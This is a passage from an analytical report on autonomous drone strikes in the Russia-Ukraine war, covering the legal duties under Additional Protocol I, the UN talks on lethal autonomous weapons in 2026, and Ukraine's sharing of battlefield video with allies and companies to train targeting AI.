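*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a person approving the final attack. Russia had apparently been trying such drones since at least May 2025, when a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare described Russian drones that selected their own targets. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day in small test groups.

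The strike was "fully autonomous" only if that term allows a person to choose the location, since someone still decided to attack a petrol station in a city. The software apparently made a navigation error, so even perfect recognition of propane tanks would not have saved the victims. A person watching the video might have steered away or crashed in the same spot.

### Interceptor drones

Interceptor drones attack other drones, so letting them choose a target is much less dangerous. Ukraine needs them most against Russia's Shahed-type drones, which carry explosives over long distances. Interceptors must be ready across a large country with as few operators as possible. Newer Shaheds are faster and can manoeuvre to escape, and Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software can react to this better than a person working through a delayed video link.

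Interceptors rely on other sensors for much of the search for targets. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, listens for low-flying drones and missiles and uses software to classify the sounds. A detection usually appears in DELTA within 12 seconds, and CSIS puts the false alarm rate at 1.6%. Air defence crews can then send an interceptor towards an object they already have good reason to think is hostile.

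Most Ukrainian interceptors still depended on a pilot in late 2025, according to Azhnyuk, who also runs a company that was testing interceptors. He said they lacked the AI of Merops, an interceptor from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. By about early 2026, both armies had some interceptors that could lock onto a target and pursue it, according to Euromaidan Press. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that would need a person only for the last step.

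Interceptors can still kill people. One could hit a crewed aircraft by mistake, and wreckage from a successful interception could fall on someone. An interceptor could also destroy a Ukrainian drone, which would waste money and might end a mission. But air defenders can reduce these risks by limiting where and when interceptors fly, and waiting for a person's approval can let a Shahed hit a block of flats. The case for autonomy is therefore much stronger for interceptors than for drones that attack people on the ground, and a count of "autonomous weapons" that combines the two would be a poor measure of the danger to civilians.

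### How close full autonomy is

Some developers expect machines that choose their own targets to become more common soon. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. He expected more adoption within 18 months. Hipp thought the next version of his company's model would match the best drone pilots. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has predicted that the country must win the race for full autonomy by 2027, but his prediction is more about what Ukraine needs than about when the technology will be ready.

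The Kyiv Independent judged full autonomy "well out of reach" and likely to remain so, because a small drone can't carry much computing power and can't rely on a distant data centre when jammers cut its link. Good cameras are also expensive to put on a drone that flies only once. According to Bondar, most of Ukraine's footage comes from cheap analogue cameras, and models trained on it can tell a tank from a person but cannot tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Russia has also tried to confuse image recognition by putting fresh paint and tyres on its aircraft after Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields.

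Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the line has already been crossed, citing both Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia, and calls for a treaty.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different standards. Azhnyuk thinks one-off demonstrations of full autonomy are already feasible, but mass deployment is still far off. The evidence from 2026 fits that distinction. Software has probably chosen the final target in at least a few attacks, though the evidence is stronger for Zaporizhzhia than for Chasiv Yar. There is little sign that either army can do this reliably or does it routinely against people.

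Unreliability is a weaker barrier to autonomous weapons than the sceptics suggest. It can delay their use by armies that want to hit soldiers and spare civilians, while less careful armies go ahead. A commander who treats everything in an area as a target, as Kokhanovskyy described, hardly needs software that can tell one person from another. Recognition errors also matter less to an army that accepts civilian deaths in the enemy's cities. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance of Ukraine letting its long-range drones choose targets soon, since they spend so long flying over Russian civilians. The Zaporizhzhia strike suggests that the same concern did not stop Russia.

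Such attacks will also be hard to count. A drone without a link may leave no video or operator's log, as Small Wars Journal pointed out, which is why the Chasiv Yar test needed a second flight to see the result. Ukraine's points scheme relies on video to confirm strikes, so crews who wanted credit would need another drone to film the attack. That gives them some reason to keep filming, but video of the impact would not show whether a pilot or a program had chosen the target.

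A drone's appearance would not show whether its pilot or its software selects the target. Because the defence ministry's codification guidance does not cover software updates, a manufacturer could win approval for a drone whose pilot selects every target and later send out an update that lets the software do it. The ministry would have to check the software after each update to know which of its drones can select targets on their own.

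## Human control and responsibility for autonomous strikes

Ukraine's planned AI law will exclude weapons, but international humanitarian law already covers drones that attack without a pilot because it applies to every weapon. Both Ukraine and Russia are parties to its main treaty on the conduct of attacks, Additional Protocol I of 1977. The protocol places duties on people, in particular on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the legal limit on a drone's autonomy depends on whether those people can still carry out their duties.

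Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, and treating a person as a civilian if their status is unclear. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to check the target and limit civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

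### When a person chose the target

According to CSIS, drone software can recognise and lock onto a target from up to two kilometres away in good conditions, and from one kilometre on average in combat. Suppose a pilot spots a Russian army truck on a farm track, checks the surroundings and marks the truck from two kilometres away. At 60 kilometres an hour, the drone takes two minutes to reach it. A jammer cuts the link after ten seconds, and the software finishes the attack without the pilot.

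The pilot met the duty of distinction by identifying the truck before marking it, but that judgement applies only to the truck. If the tracking software jumps to a nearby car, nobody has decided that the car is a military object.

Legally, proportionality depends on what the pilot could reasonably expect at the time. If a family walks up to the truck a minute later, that does not make the decision unlawful if the pilot had no reason to expect anyone. The pilot would have good reason to expect people on a village street at noon.

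Precaution is harder, because nobody can call off the drone once the link fails. The law requires only feasible precautions, and an artillery crew cannot recall a shell either. But a drone crew that faces jamming every day knows before launch that it may lose the ability to cancel the attack, so it has to take precautions earlier. For example, it can mark the target from closer range or set the software to abandon the attack if the link fails near houses. The protocol also forbids attacking soldiers who surrender, and nobody would see them surrendering after the link fails.

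The attack is probably lawful if the unsupervised flight is short and the surroundings are predictable. A longer lock-on range allows more time for conditions to change after the pilot's decision, so better software can make the attack harder to justify legally if crews use its full range.

### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of terminal guidance software would want to know how often it switches to the wrong object, what it does when it loses the target, and whether it works as well in snow or among buildings. They would have to reject a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target. More often they would approve a weapon with conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns.

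The protocol prescribes no procedure and does not require states to publish their legal reviews, so it is unclear whether Ukraine conducts them for its AI drones. None of the five documents that a manufacturer submits for approval is a legal review, though the defence ministry's lawyers could do one separately. Software updates complicate the duty to review, because an update that lets a drone choose its own targets changes the weapon so much that the earlier review no longer describes it. The planned working group on ethics and law could recommend a new review after such updates.

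### Who answers for a wrong hit

Suppose the drone switches to the car and kills a civilian driver. If the attack broke the protocol, Ukraine is responsible for it as a state and may owe compensation, even if no individual committed a crime. If the crew took every feasible precaution and the software failed unexpectedly, there may be no violation.

Article 438 of Ukraine's Criminal Code punishes war crimes, but it may not apply to the pilot, who marked a real army truck and did not intend to kill the driver. In March 2022, parliament added a defence to the code for people who harm the aggressor while resisting the invasion. The defence does not cover violations of the laws of war, so it would not protect a crew that deliberately attacked civilians.

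Command responsibility makes superiors liable if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Ukraine added this rule to its Criminal Code in October 2024, before it joined the International Criminal Court on 1 January 2025. The rule applies only if a subordinate commits a crime, and a drone is neither a subordinate nor able to commit a crime. If the software failed and the pilot did nothing criminal, the commander is not liable under this rule. A commander who kept ordering these drone flights after several reports of drones switching targets to civilian cars could be directly guilty of a crime, or could face a lesser charge of military negligence.

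Ukrainian prosecutors would probably have to bring any war crimes case against a Ukrainian over an autonomous strike. When Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court, it declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own citizens.

### When the software chooses the target

Now suppose the link fails before the pilot sees any target. The software searches a square two kilometres on each side, finds three trucks and attacks the one with the highest recognition score. People chose the place, the time and the kind of object to attack, but the software chose which truck to hit.

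Before an autonomous strike, the commander has to make the legal judgements for the whole area. Software that recognises a truck has not shown that it belongs to an army, and the share of its "military" labels that are wrong depends heavily on how many civilian trucks are nearby. For example, software might label as military 90% of military trucks and 2% of civilian ones. On a stretch of front with 50 military trucks and one civilian truck, almost every truck it labels as military would be military. On a road with ten military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones, it would label nine military trucks and 20 civilian ones as military, so about two-thirds of the trucks it labelled as military would be civilian. The same software could therefore be fairly safe at a front emptied of civilians but disastrous near a town.

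Proportionality raises a similar problem. A commander who doesn't know which truck the drone will attack can't weigh the truck's value against the harm to people near it, unless almost no civilians are in the area or any target there would justify very little harm. To satisfy the requirement of precaution, the commander would have to explain why it was not feasible to use a drone with a fibre-optic cable, whose pilot could have looked at the target.

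Small Wars Journal states that humanitarian law requires human judgement on all three duties. This reading is common, but the protocol does not expressly forbid a machine from selecting a target, and states disagree about how specific the human judgement must be. A commander who sends such a drone into an empty trench system has a plausible legal case, but one who sends it into an inhabited village, knowing it cannot tell soldiers from civilians, is probably ordering an indiscriminate attack.

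The journal also discusses whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state would be accountable. The village commander is an easy case because the decision to launch is itself the wrongful act. A commander who took a serious but uncertain risk is harder to convict. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The hardest case is when the engineers, testers and commander each acted reasonably and the drone still killed civilians. The victims might then be able to seek compensation only from the state.

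Investigators would also struggle to establish the facts, since a drone without a link may leave no video or operator's log. Keeping records on the ground would partly solve this, because they would survive the loss of the drone. A unit could store the software version, the search area, the permitted kinds of target and the name of the officer who approved the launch.

### What Ukraine has committed itself to

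UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. The Ukrainian state runs UNITED24 Media, so the article is a fair guide to the official position but not independent evidence of what crews do. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, which could be consistent with the prohibition if the prohibition is in internal orders. It is unclear which order contains it, who can grant exceptions and what happens to a crew that ignores it. Since the army buys drones with terminal guidance, the rule presumably requires a person to approve the target before the software takes over, as in the farm-track attack.

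In 2025 CSIS found that people still made the decisions to engage, and it described this as human in the loop, with operators able to override the software. A person is in the loop only if the weapon waits for their approval to attack. If the weapon can attack without approval while a person watches and can stop it, that person is on the loop. The pilot of the farm-track drone is in the loop until he marks the truck, on the loop for the next ten seconds, and has no control after that. An order that required only a "human in the loop" would not settle how long a drone may operate without human control.

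Over the longer term, the armed forces want as much autonomy as is useful, with people deciding only whether to engage a target. The tests that Mykhailo Fedorov reported in Crimea suggest that people do not always make even that decision. The ministry could drop the requirement for a human decision altogether by changing its own orders.

Ukraine's voting record on United Nations resolutions about autonomous weapons is mixed. It did not oppose or abstain on the first, in November 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). But it abstained in December 2024, when 166 states voted in favour and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). A year later the resolution passed by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions. The United Nations'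 *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* does not list Ukraine among the states that opposed or abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. Small Wars Journal states that Ukraine has supported such resolutions but does not mention the abstention.

Ukraine's reason for abstaining in 2024 is unclear. Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that many of the states that opposed the resolution or abstained were investing heavily in military AI. Fear of Russia may also have mattered, since Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained too, although Finland and Norway, which border Russia, voted in favour. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the 2024 resolution set up extra consultations among all UN members, while the 2025 one only encouraged further exchanges and left the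 main work to the existing talks in Geneva. States that preferred the Geneva talks could support the later text more easily.

Neither these resolutions nor the international declarations on responsible military AI bind Ukraine. Ukraine appears to have endorsed the best-known declaration, which the United States launched in 2023, but its position on the texts from the later REAIM summits on military AI is less clear. The US-led declaration calls for states to conduct legal reviews of new systems, train users not to trust them too much, and keep safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that malfunctions. A drone without a radio link can meet that last requirement only if its software detects the malfunction.

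### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from a draft by the convention's expert group, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). The group adopted its final report on 4 September, according to its chair (United Nations, 2026). The report contains elements of a possible agreement but does not settle whether the agreement would be legally binding.

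The convention's parties met from 16 November to decide what to do with it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations. The conference ended on 21 November, with the parties agreeing only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text grew weaker on the last night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up their demand for a binding protocol. At about 2 a.m. the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3.30 a.m. both were gone. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats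 told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while American delegates sought a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report. The United States was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

The same summary lists Ukraine among the European and NATO states that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol. The category is vague, because Britain, France and Germany resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Ukraine also risked little by taking this position, since Russia could veto any rule that would have bound both countries.

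Ukraine has no new international duties on autonomous weapons and is unlikely to get any from this process before 2028. Campaigners want states to negotiate a treaty in another forum, where Russia's consent isn't needed. Such a treaty could bind Ukraine but not Russia, an outcome Ukrainian officials object to.

### Survival and its limits

The Ukrainian case for autonomy starts from Russia's larger population. According to CSIS, the armed forces' central aim is to replace soldiers in direct combat with machines, a goal that Ukrainian military and industry officials repeatedly expressed in interviews. Requiring a pilot for every strike also exposes that pilot to attack. Officials add that Russia would not follow such a rule, so Ukraine would lose lives and ground by following it.

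Supporters also argue that machines can make fewer mistakes than exhausted people. According to CSIS, recognition software reduces the effects of human weaknesses such as fatigue, stress and uneven skill. CSIS also found that the software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the eye. If a drone hits the right truck the first time, further strikes on it are unnecessary.

UNITED24 Media asked Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, about the survival argument. "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible," he said. Governments often do act this way. For example, Ukraine had joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia never joined, but in June 2025 President Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw from it.

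But the survival argument is a much weaker reason to ignore existing law. The duty to protect civilians does not lapse when the other side breaks it, and the protocol forbids reprisals against civilians. In occupied Crimea, where Fedorov reported the tests, a drone that mistakes a civilian car for a military one is also likely to kill someone Ukraine regards as its own citizen. The argument is therefore strongest against new limits that would weaken Ukraine's military without protecting many civilians.

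The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, holds that people must make the legal judgements because the law is addressed to people. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons if their targets, area, duration and scale of use were limited and a person could intervene.

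Stop Killer Robots similarly wants some autonomous weapons banned and the rest kept under "meaningful human control". It objects partly on moral grounds, arguing that letting software decide to kill treats a person as data. That objection would remain even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

In practice, the ICRC's position is closer to Ukraine's than the public debate suggests. The ICRC's limits would probably allow interceptor drones to attack Shaheds, and might allow software to select a tank as a target on a stretch of front emptied of civilians, if a person could still stop the attack. They would rule out the reported Chasiv Yar test, in which drones attacked whatever they found, and the Ukrainian ministry's own rules apparently would too. The ICRC and Ukraine mainly disagree over whether such limits should be binding on a country whose enemy rejects them.

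Small Wars Journal proposes international standards for testing, evaluation and accountability as a middle ground between a ban and no rules. Ukraine could adopt such standards on its own without giving up any weapon that passes the tests.

### What nobody has measured

Some of the dispute is about facts, above all whether software attacks the wrong target more or less often than a pilot does. The usual Ukrainian success rates count drones that reached the chosen target, so a strike on a farmer's van that the pilot mistook for an army vehicle would still count as a success. UNITED24 Media mentions success rates of up to 95% for AI-assisted interceptors, but those attack other drones. No public figures compare wrongful strikes by pilots and by software under similar conditions.

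The two sides also disagree about how much protection human approval gives. Hoskins called the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators nearly always come under pressure to defer to a faster system that seems to know more. He added that an operator who correctly disagrees with the AI changes nothing. That goes too far, since the operator may have saved a life. But he is right about the incentives, because Ukraine's points scheme rewards confirmed hits and not restraint.

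Experience elsewhere partly supports him. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, although human crews were operating the batteries. Accounts of Israeli targeting systems also describe hurried approvals. These cases show that a person's presence is not enough, but they cannot be used to estimate how often Ukrainian pilots accept a wrong suggestion. A pilot who finds and marks the truck without help is also less exposed to this problem than one who approves a box that software has already drawn.

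Ukraine could measure how well software chooses targets, and how often pilots accept its mistakes, without giving it any more control. The defence ministry could run recognition models on recordings of piloted flights and compare the targets they choose with what the pilots attacked and what later reconnaissance found. In simulators, trainers could insert false target suggestions and count how many the pilots accept when they have thirty seconds to decide and when they have five. If most pilots accepted them at five seconds, the ministry would know that its rule requiring human approval protects few people when pilots have so little time.

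## Sharing battlefield data with foreign governments and firms

Developers need recordings of drone flights to build targeting software, and the recordings could also show how often that software makes mistakes. Ukrainian forces have been collecting them since 2022. In March 2026 the government began letting allies train their own AI on the recordings, on condition that the footage stays under Ukrainian control.

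### From drone video to a trained model

A drone crew that films a Russian tank can stream the video to DELTA, the army's battle management system, where a recognition model marks the tank for analysts. The model processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. The 70% is hard to interpret because the ministry gives no false alarm rate and does not explain how it counted the targets the model missed.

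Before anyone can train a new model on the video, somebody has to pick out useful frames, draw a box around the tank in each one and label it. "Walrus", the National Guard drone developer, told Euromaidan Press in *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that preparing the data and training were the slowest and most expensive parts of the work. He thought good labels mattered far more than a good model. For example, drones will attack burnt-out wrecks if the labels mark them as tanks.

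The developer then trains a model inside a secure computer system that the state controls. Training produces a set of weights, the internal numbers that determine the model's answers. The developer should keep some whole flights out of the training and test the model on them. Two frames filmed a second apart are nearly identical, so training a model on one and testing it on the other would make it look better than it is. The finished weights for a small drone may take up only tens of megabytes, and the model can run without any of the footage.

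*Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) puts the total amount of raw video at more than two million hours, with over five terabytes added every day. But *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* (Macaulay, 2026) cites military analyst Samuel Bendett's estimate of two million hours for late 2024, so the total is probably much higher by now.

Partners train on a far smaller labelled collection of about five million frames, which would last about 56 hours at 25 frames a second. The frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, so they are much more varied than 56 hours of continuous film. The number of labelled frames is still a better guide to what a partner gets than the hours of video.

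### The Dataroom and Avengers Labs

Ukraine offers this kind of training on two platforms, which press accounts sometimes merge into one.

The Brave1 Dataroom opened in January 2026. Ukraine's defence and digital ministries, its armed forces and a military intelligence research institute set it up with Palantir, an American data analysis company, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Its first datasets were ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed-type drones, because the ministry wanted interceptors that could find and destroy them with little human help. By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

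Avengers Labs belongs to the defence ministry's Centre for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies, which also developed DELTA. The centre developed the Avengers Labs platform in-house, and the ministry's announcements do not describe any role for Palantir in it.

| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Brave1, with the defence ministry and other state bodies | The defence ministry's innovation centre |
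| Software | Palantir's | Developed by the centre |
| Data | Ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets | Five million labelled frames of ground and aerial targets, mostly from DELTA |
| Who may enter | Ukrainian developers, after a security check | Approved Ukrainian companies, partner governments and foreign companies |

Some of the confusion comes from the names. Macaulay noted that the platform did not seem to have a name yet when the government approved access for allies on 12 March 2026. "Avengers" was already the name of the recognition software in DELTA. DroneXL (2026) describes Avengers Labs, the training platform, as taking in about 100,000 drone feeds a month, but the ministry gives that figure for the recognition software. Ritters wrote that allied governments and companies had "direct access" to the footage, which the March rules forbid.

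According to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models*, the Dataroom could later also become a channel for passing battle-tested algorithms to allies. Allies would then receive finished software rather than train on the data themselves.

### The terms of access

Cabinet Resolution No. 310 of 12 March 2026 governs access to Avengers Labs. The resolution set up another experimental project, so parliament did not have to vote on it. The law firm Asters summarises the conditions in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*.

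A company can qualify if it is already a defence supplier or contractor, is critical to the armed forces, or appears in a state register of bidders. It sends the defence ministry a proposal with proof that it has no links to Russia and is under no sanctions, and the ministry has 30 days to review the proposal. Ukrainian companies pay nothing. Foreign defence authorities can join under a treaty or a simpler access agreement. The resolution excludes Russia, countries with serious weaknesses in their money-laundering controls, countries under EU arms restrictions, and places that Ukraine lists as offshore zones.

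Each agreement must state where and for how long the company may use the platform, whether it pays, whether it may use subcontractors, how the ministry will check compliance, and what happens after a breach. No company gets exclusive access, and nobody may extract, copy or share the footage.

The ministry can also limit the data each user works with. Ruslan Prylypko of the volunteer technology group Aerorozvidka told the think tank CEPA that a company building interceptors for Shahed drones needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles but none of tanks or trenches. Showing a company only the pictures it needs makes the platform more useful to it and reduces what it could leak.

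Asters' list of contract terms includes no limit on a trained model's autonomy. The defence ministry describes two common uses of models trained on the dataset. One is terminal guidance. In the other, the drone enters an area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". That logic could require the drone to wait for a person's approval, or it could allow an attack without approval, which the ministry's stated policy prohibits. A foreign army that trained a model for the second use would decide, under its own rules and international law, whether a person had to approve the attack.

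### What partners take home

When a partner leaves, it keeps the model weights and whatever its engineers have learned, such as how Russian crews disguise vehicles or which camera angles cause the most errors. Ukraine can close the partner's account, but it can't remove the weights from a drone in another country or make the engineers forget what they learned.

It is unclear whether Ukraine keeps any rights in these models. Asters includes AI models among the military goods that the project can produce, but does not list ownership among the terms of access agreements. In April 2026 the government approved a policy on defence inventions under which contracts should settle who owns the results of a project and who may use them. The answer therefore probably varies between agreements.

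Ukraine's position is stronger for technology the state owns, which presumably includes DELTA's recognition model. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes rules, in force since 2 July 2026, for licensing the state's defence inventions to Ukrainian and foreign users. Licensees usually pay a fee, at least 25% of which goes to the inventors. An exclusive licence requires a competition, and the state can end a licence if the holder doesn't use the invention in time. These rules would cover a company's own model only if the company's access agreement made the state the owner.

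Export control may give Ukraine some further power over models trained on the platform. The defence ministry needs permission from the State Export Control Service to export military goods from the project. But when a foreign company retrieves a model it designed and trained, it is unclear whether the ministry has exported anything. An access agreement could settle this by requiring the ministry's approval before the model's weights leave the platform.

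### The agreements with Britain, Germany and Denmark

Britain has gone furthest. Its June 2025 agreement with Ukraine was meant to bring data from the front into British drone production, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). On 24 August 2026, President Zelensky and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an AI partnership that includes access to the Avengers Labs platform. The British government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026), named the fibre-optic sensor maker Sintela, the AI company Mind Foundry and the simulation company Skyral as participants in pilot projects. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially for drones that have lost their radio link or satellite navigation, according to Livingstone's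 *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026).

British officials called this the first time Ukraine had opened its wartime data to an outside government. But Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reported that in April Ukraine had announced a partnership that would give Germany data from DELTA and other military systems to train AI. Livingstone says, more carefully, that Ukraine had shared data with allies before and that Britain was the first to get access to the training platform. It is unclear whether Germany has since joined Avengers Labs.

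Denmark followed in November. The Ukrainian and Danish defence ministers signed a letter of intent on AI and data and plan a joint working group, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). Access to Avengers Labs comes from a separate agreement between Ukraine's defence ministry and the Danish defence AI centre, InternetUA reported. Both countries' forces should be able to use the new models, but the Danish ministry did not announce what tasks the models would do or when they would be ready, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026).

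Some foreign companies had training data before any of these deals with Avengers Labs. Euromaidan Press reported in March that the German company Lancelot Systems had already trained its AI on "millions" of videos. Palantir and other foreign companies have worked with Ukrainian data since the start of the full-scale invasion. The platform therefore brings some order to an existing trade and gives the ministry one place to set the terms.

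### Data as a source of leverage

In *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (2026), Jake Steckler of the research organisation GovAI and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think other countries should learn from these terms. The United States and China dominate advanced AI, and most other countries cannot build comparable systems, so they will depend on foreign providers who can cut them off. Steckler and Winter-Levy think the best response for these countries is to control something that the leading powers need and cannot easily produce. The Dutch company ASML is in that position because every maker of advanced chips needs its machines.

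Ukraine has cheap, quickly improving drones and the data they record. A country that hands over a dataset immediately loses most of its bargaining power. Ukraine keeps its footage and constantly adds to it, which gives partners a reason to come back. A partner that leaves will have a model that slowly goes out of date. Steckler and Winter-Levy do not think Ukraine could credibly threaten to withhold the data from a much stronger country on which it depends. They expect Ukraine's leverage to come from making a break harmful to both sides.

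The argument relies on the data ageing, and there is good reason to think it does. Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, so a model trained on older pictures may not recognise a modified tank, as CEPA's article on the scheme pointed out. But this also means the leverage depends on the fighting, because partners would have little new footage to come back for if the war stopped. Some data will also age more slowly. The outline of a Shahed probably changes less than the improvised armour on a tank, so a partner interested only in air defence could leave sooner.

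Computer-generated images are a possible substitute for real battlefield footage. They are easy to label because the program that draws a tank already has its position. But models trained on them often perform worse in real mud, smoke and jamming. Steckler and Winter-Levy conclude that the images can't yet replace real footage, though they are improving quickly. If they become good enough for most of the training, partners may still want Ukrainian footage to test the resulting models. Ukraine's advantage would then be smaller, because testing needs far fewer frames than training, but it would last longer.

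The United States and Israel also have combat data of their own. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that most of it comes from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents, so it would be of little use in training a model for a war between two large armies that use many drones. That seems right for tanks and trenches but less convincing for Shahed drones, because Iran has fired them in large numbers at Gulf states, which have probably recorded many of them. The US Navy stores very little of the roughly 150 terabytes of sensor data its warships produce each day. Storing more of it would help the Americans at sea, but it would not help a small drone recognize a camouflaged truck.

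Ukraine's need for aid is the hardest problem for the argument. Hunder (2026) reported in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* that the government opened the data to allies to try to keep their interest and funding in the fifth year of the full-scale war. Ukraine also needs their engineers. The ministry wants computer vision and AI on every drone at the front and is expanding its work with foreign companies to achieve this. Data alone is not enough. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by matching terrain images, told Euromaidan Press that AI engineers given such data would first ask what they were supposed to do with it.

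The British deal is the best evidence so far, but it is unclear whether Britain shared missile technology in exchange for the data. Shortly before the signing, Britain agreed to let the missile maker MBDA release classified information on British parts of the SCALP long-range missile so that Ukraine could assemble it locally. DroneXL treats this as part of the exchange. The British announcement mentions the missile decision alongside the deal, but lists access to British universities, researchers and technology companies as what Ukraine gets "in return". Britain had also given Ukraine long-range missiles for years before gaining access to Avengers Labs, so it might well have released the information anyway.

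Denmark raises the same difficulty. Its minister agreed at the November meeting to speed up deliveries of air defence equipment, according to InternetUA, but these were part of existing aid packages, and Denmark was already paying Ukrainian factories to make weapons. A better test would be a reluctant government that decided to help Ukraine after getting the data. Steckler and Winter-Levy describe American military support as Kyiv's immediate goal, and the United States is not among the three governments with these agreements. So far, sharing data seems to have strengthened relationships that Ukraine already had.

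### Dependence on Palantir

Ukraine is dependent in the same way. More than 100 Ukrainian companies now train models in an environment that runs on software from one American company, Palantir. Palantir could raise its prices or change its terms, and the US government could restrict what the company provides. Washington did something similar in March 2025, when it temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government programme.

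Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, said at the launch that the arrangement benefits Ukrainian engineers by giving them advanced military software together with unique wartime data. A country under attack has good reason to use a finished product, since building an equivalent would take skilled people away from other work.

The danger also seems limited for now. Ukrainian service members collected the images, and the larger collection is on the ministry's own platform. If the Dataroom closed, developers could probably move to Avengers Labs, which also has pictures of Shaheds. The more their work relied on Palantir's tools, the more time they would lose. The ministry could reduce that loss by keeping its own copy of the Dataroom's images and labels in a common format and checking once a year that a model can be trained without Palantir.

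### What a leak could reveal

Walrus warned that training footage can contain highly sensitive information about where units operate, what tactics they use and how they choose targets. The defence ministry's main protections are to anonymise the data, release them only after a delay, and keep companies inside a secure perimeter from which they cannot download the dataset.

The delay probably helps most, because a position that a unit left months ago is of little use to Russian artillery. But tactics change more slowly than positions, so old footage could still show Russian analysts how Ukrainian crews approach a target. Anonymisation helps less, because deleting a video's coordinates leaves details such as a road junction or church tower, which investigators routinely use to locate footage.

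Data can still leave a platform that bans downloads. If the platform displays frames, an employee could photograph the screen. A dishonest developer could also write training code that hides some of the images in the model's weights, which the company is allowed to take. The ministry could make this harder by supplying the training code itself, or by inspecting weight files that are much larger than the task requires.

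Russia might gain more from stealing a trained model than from a leak of the data. Most of the labels mark Russian equipment, which Russian drones have no reason to attack, so the data would not give Russia a ready-made targeting system. Some of it could still apply to Ukrainian targets, because both armies use some of the same Soviet-designed vehicles and their soldiers look much alike. With a copy of the model, Russian engineers could test paint, nets and decoys until it failed, then send the best disguise to the front. They could get a copy from a crashed drone, just as Ukrainian experts read the code on the Russian computer from Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine's own drones create this risk too, but every additional army that uses a similar model increases it.

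### The people in the footage

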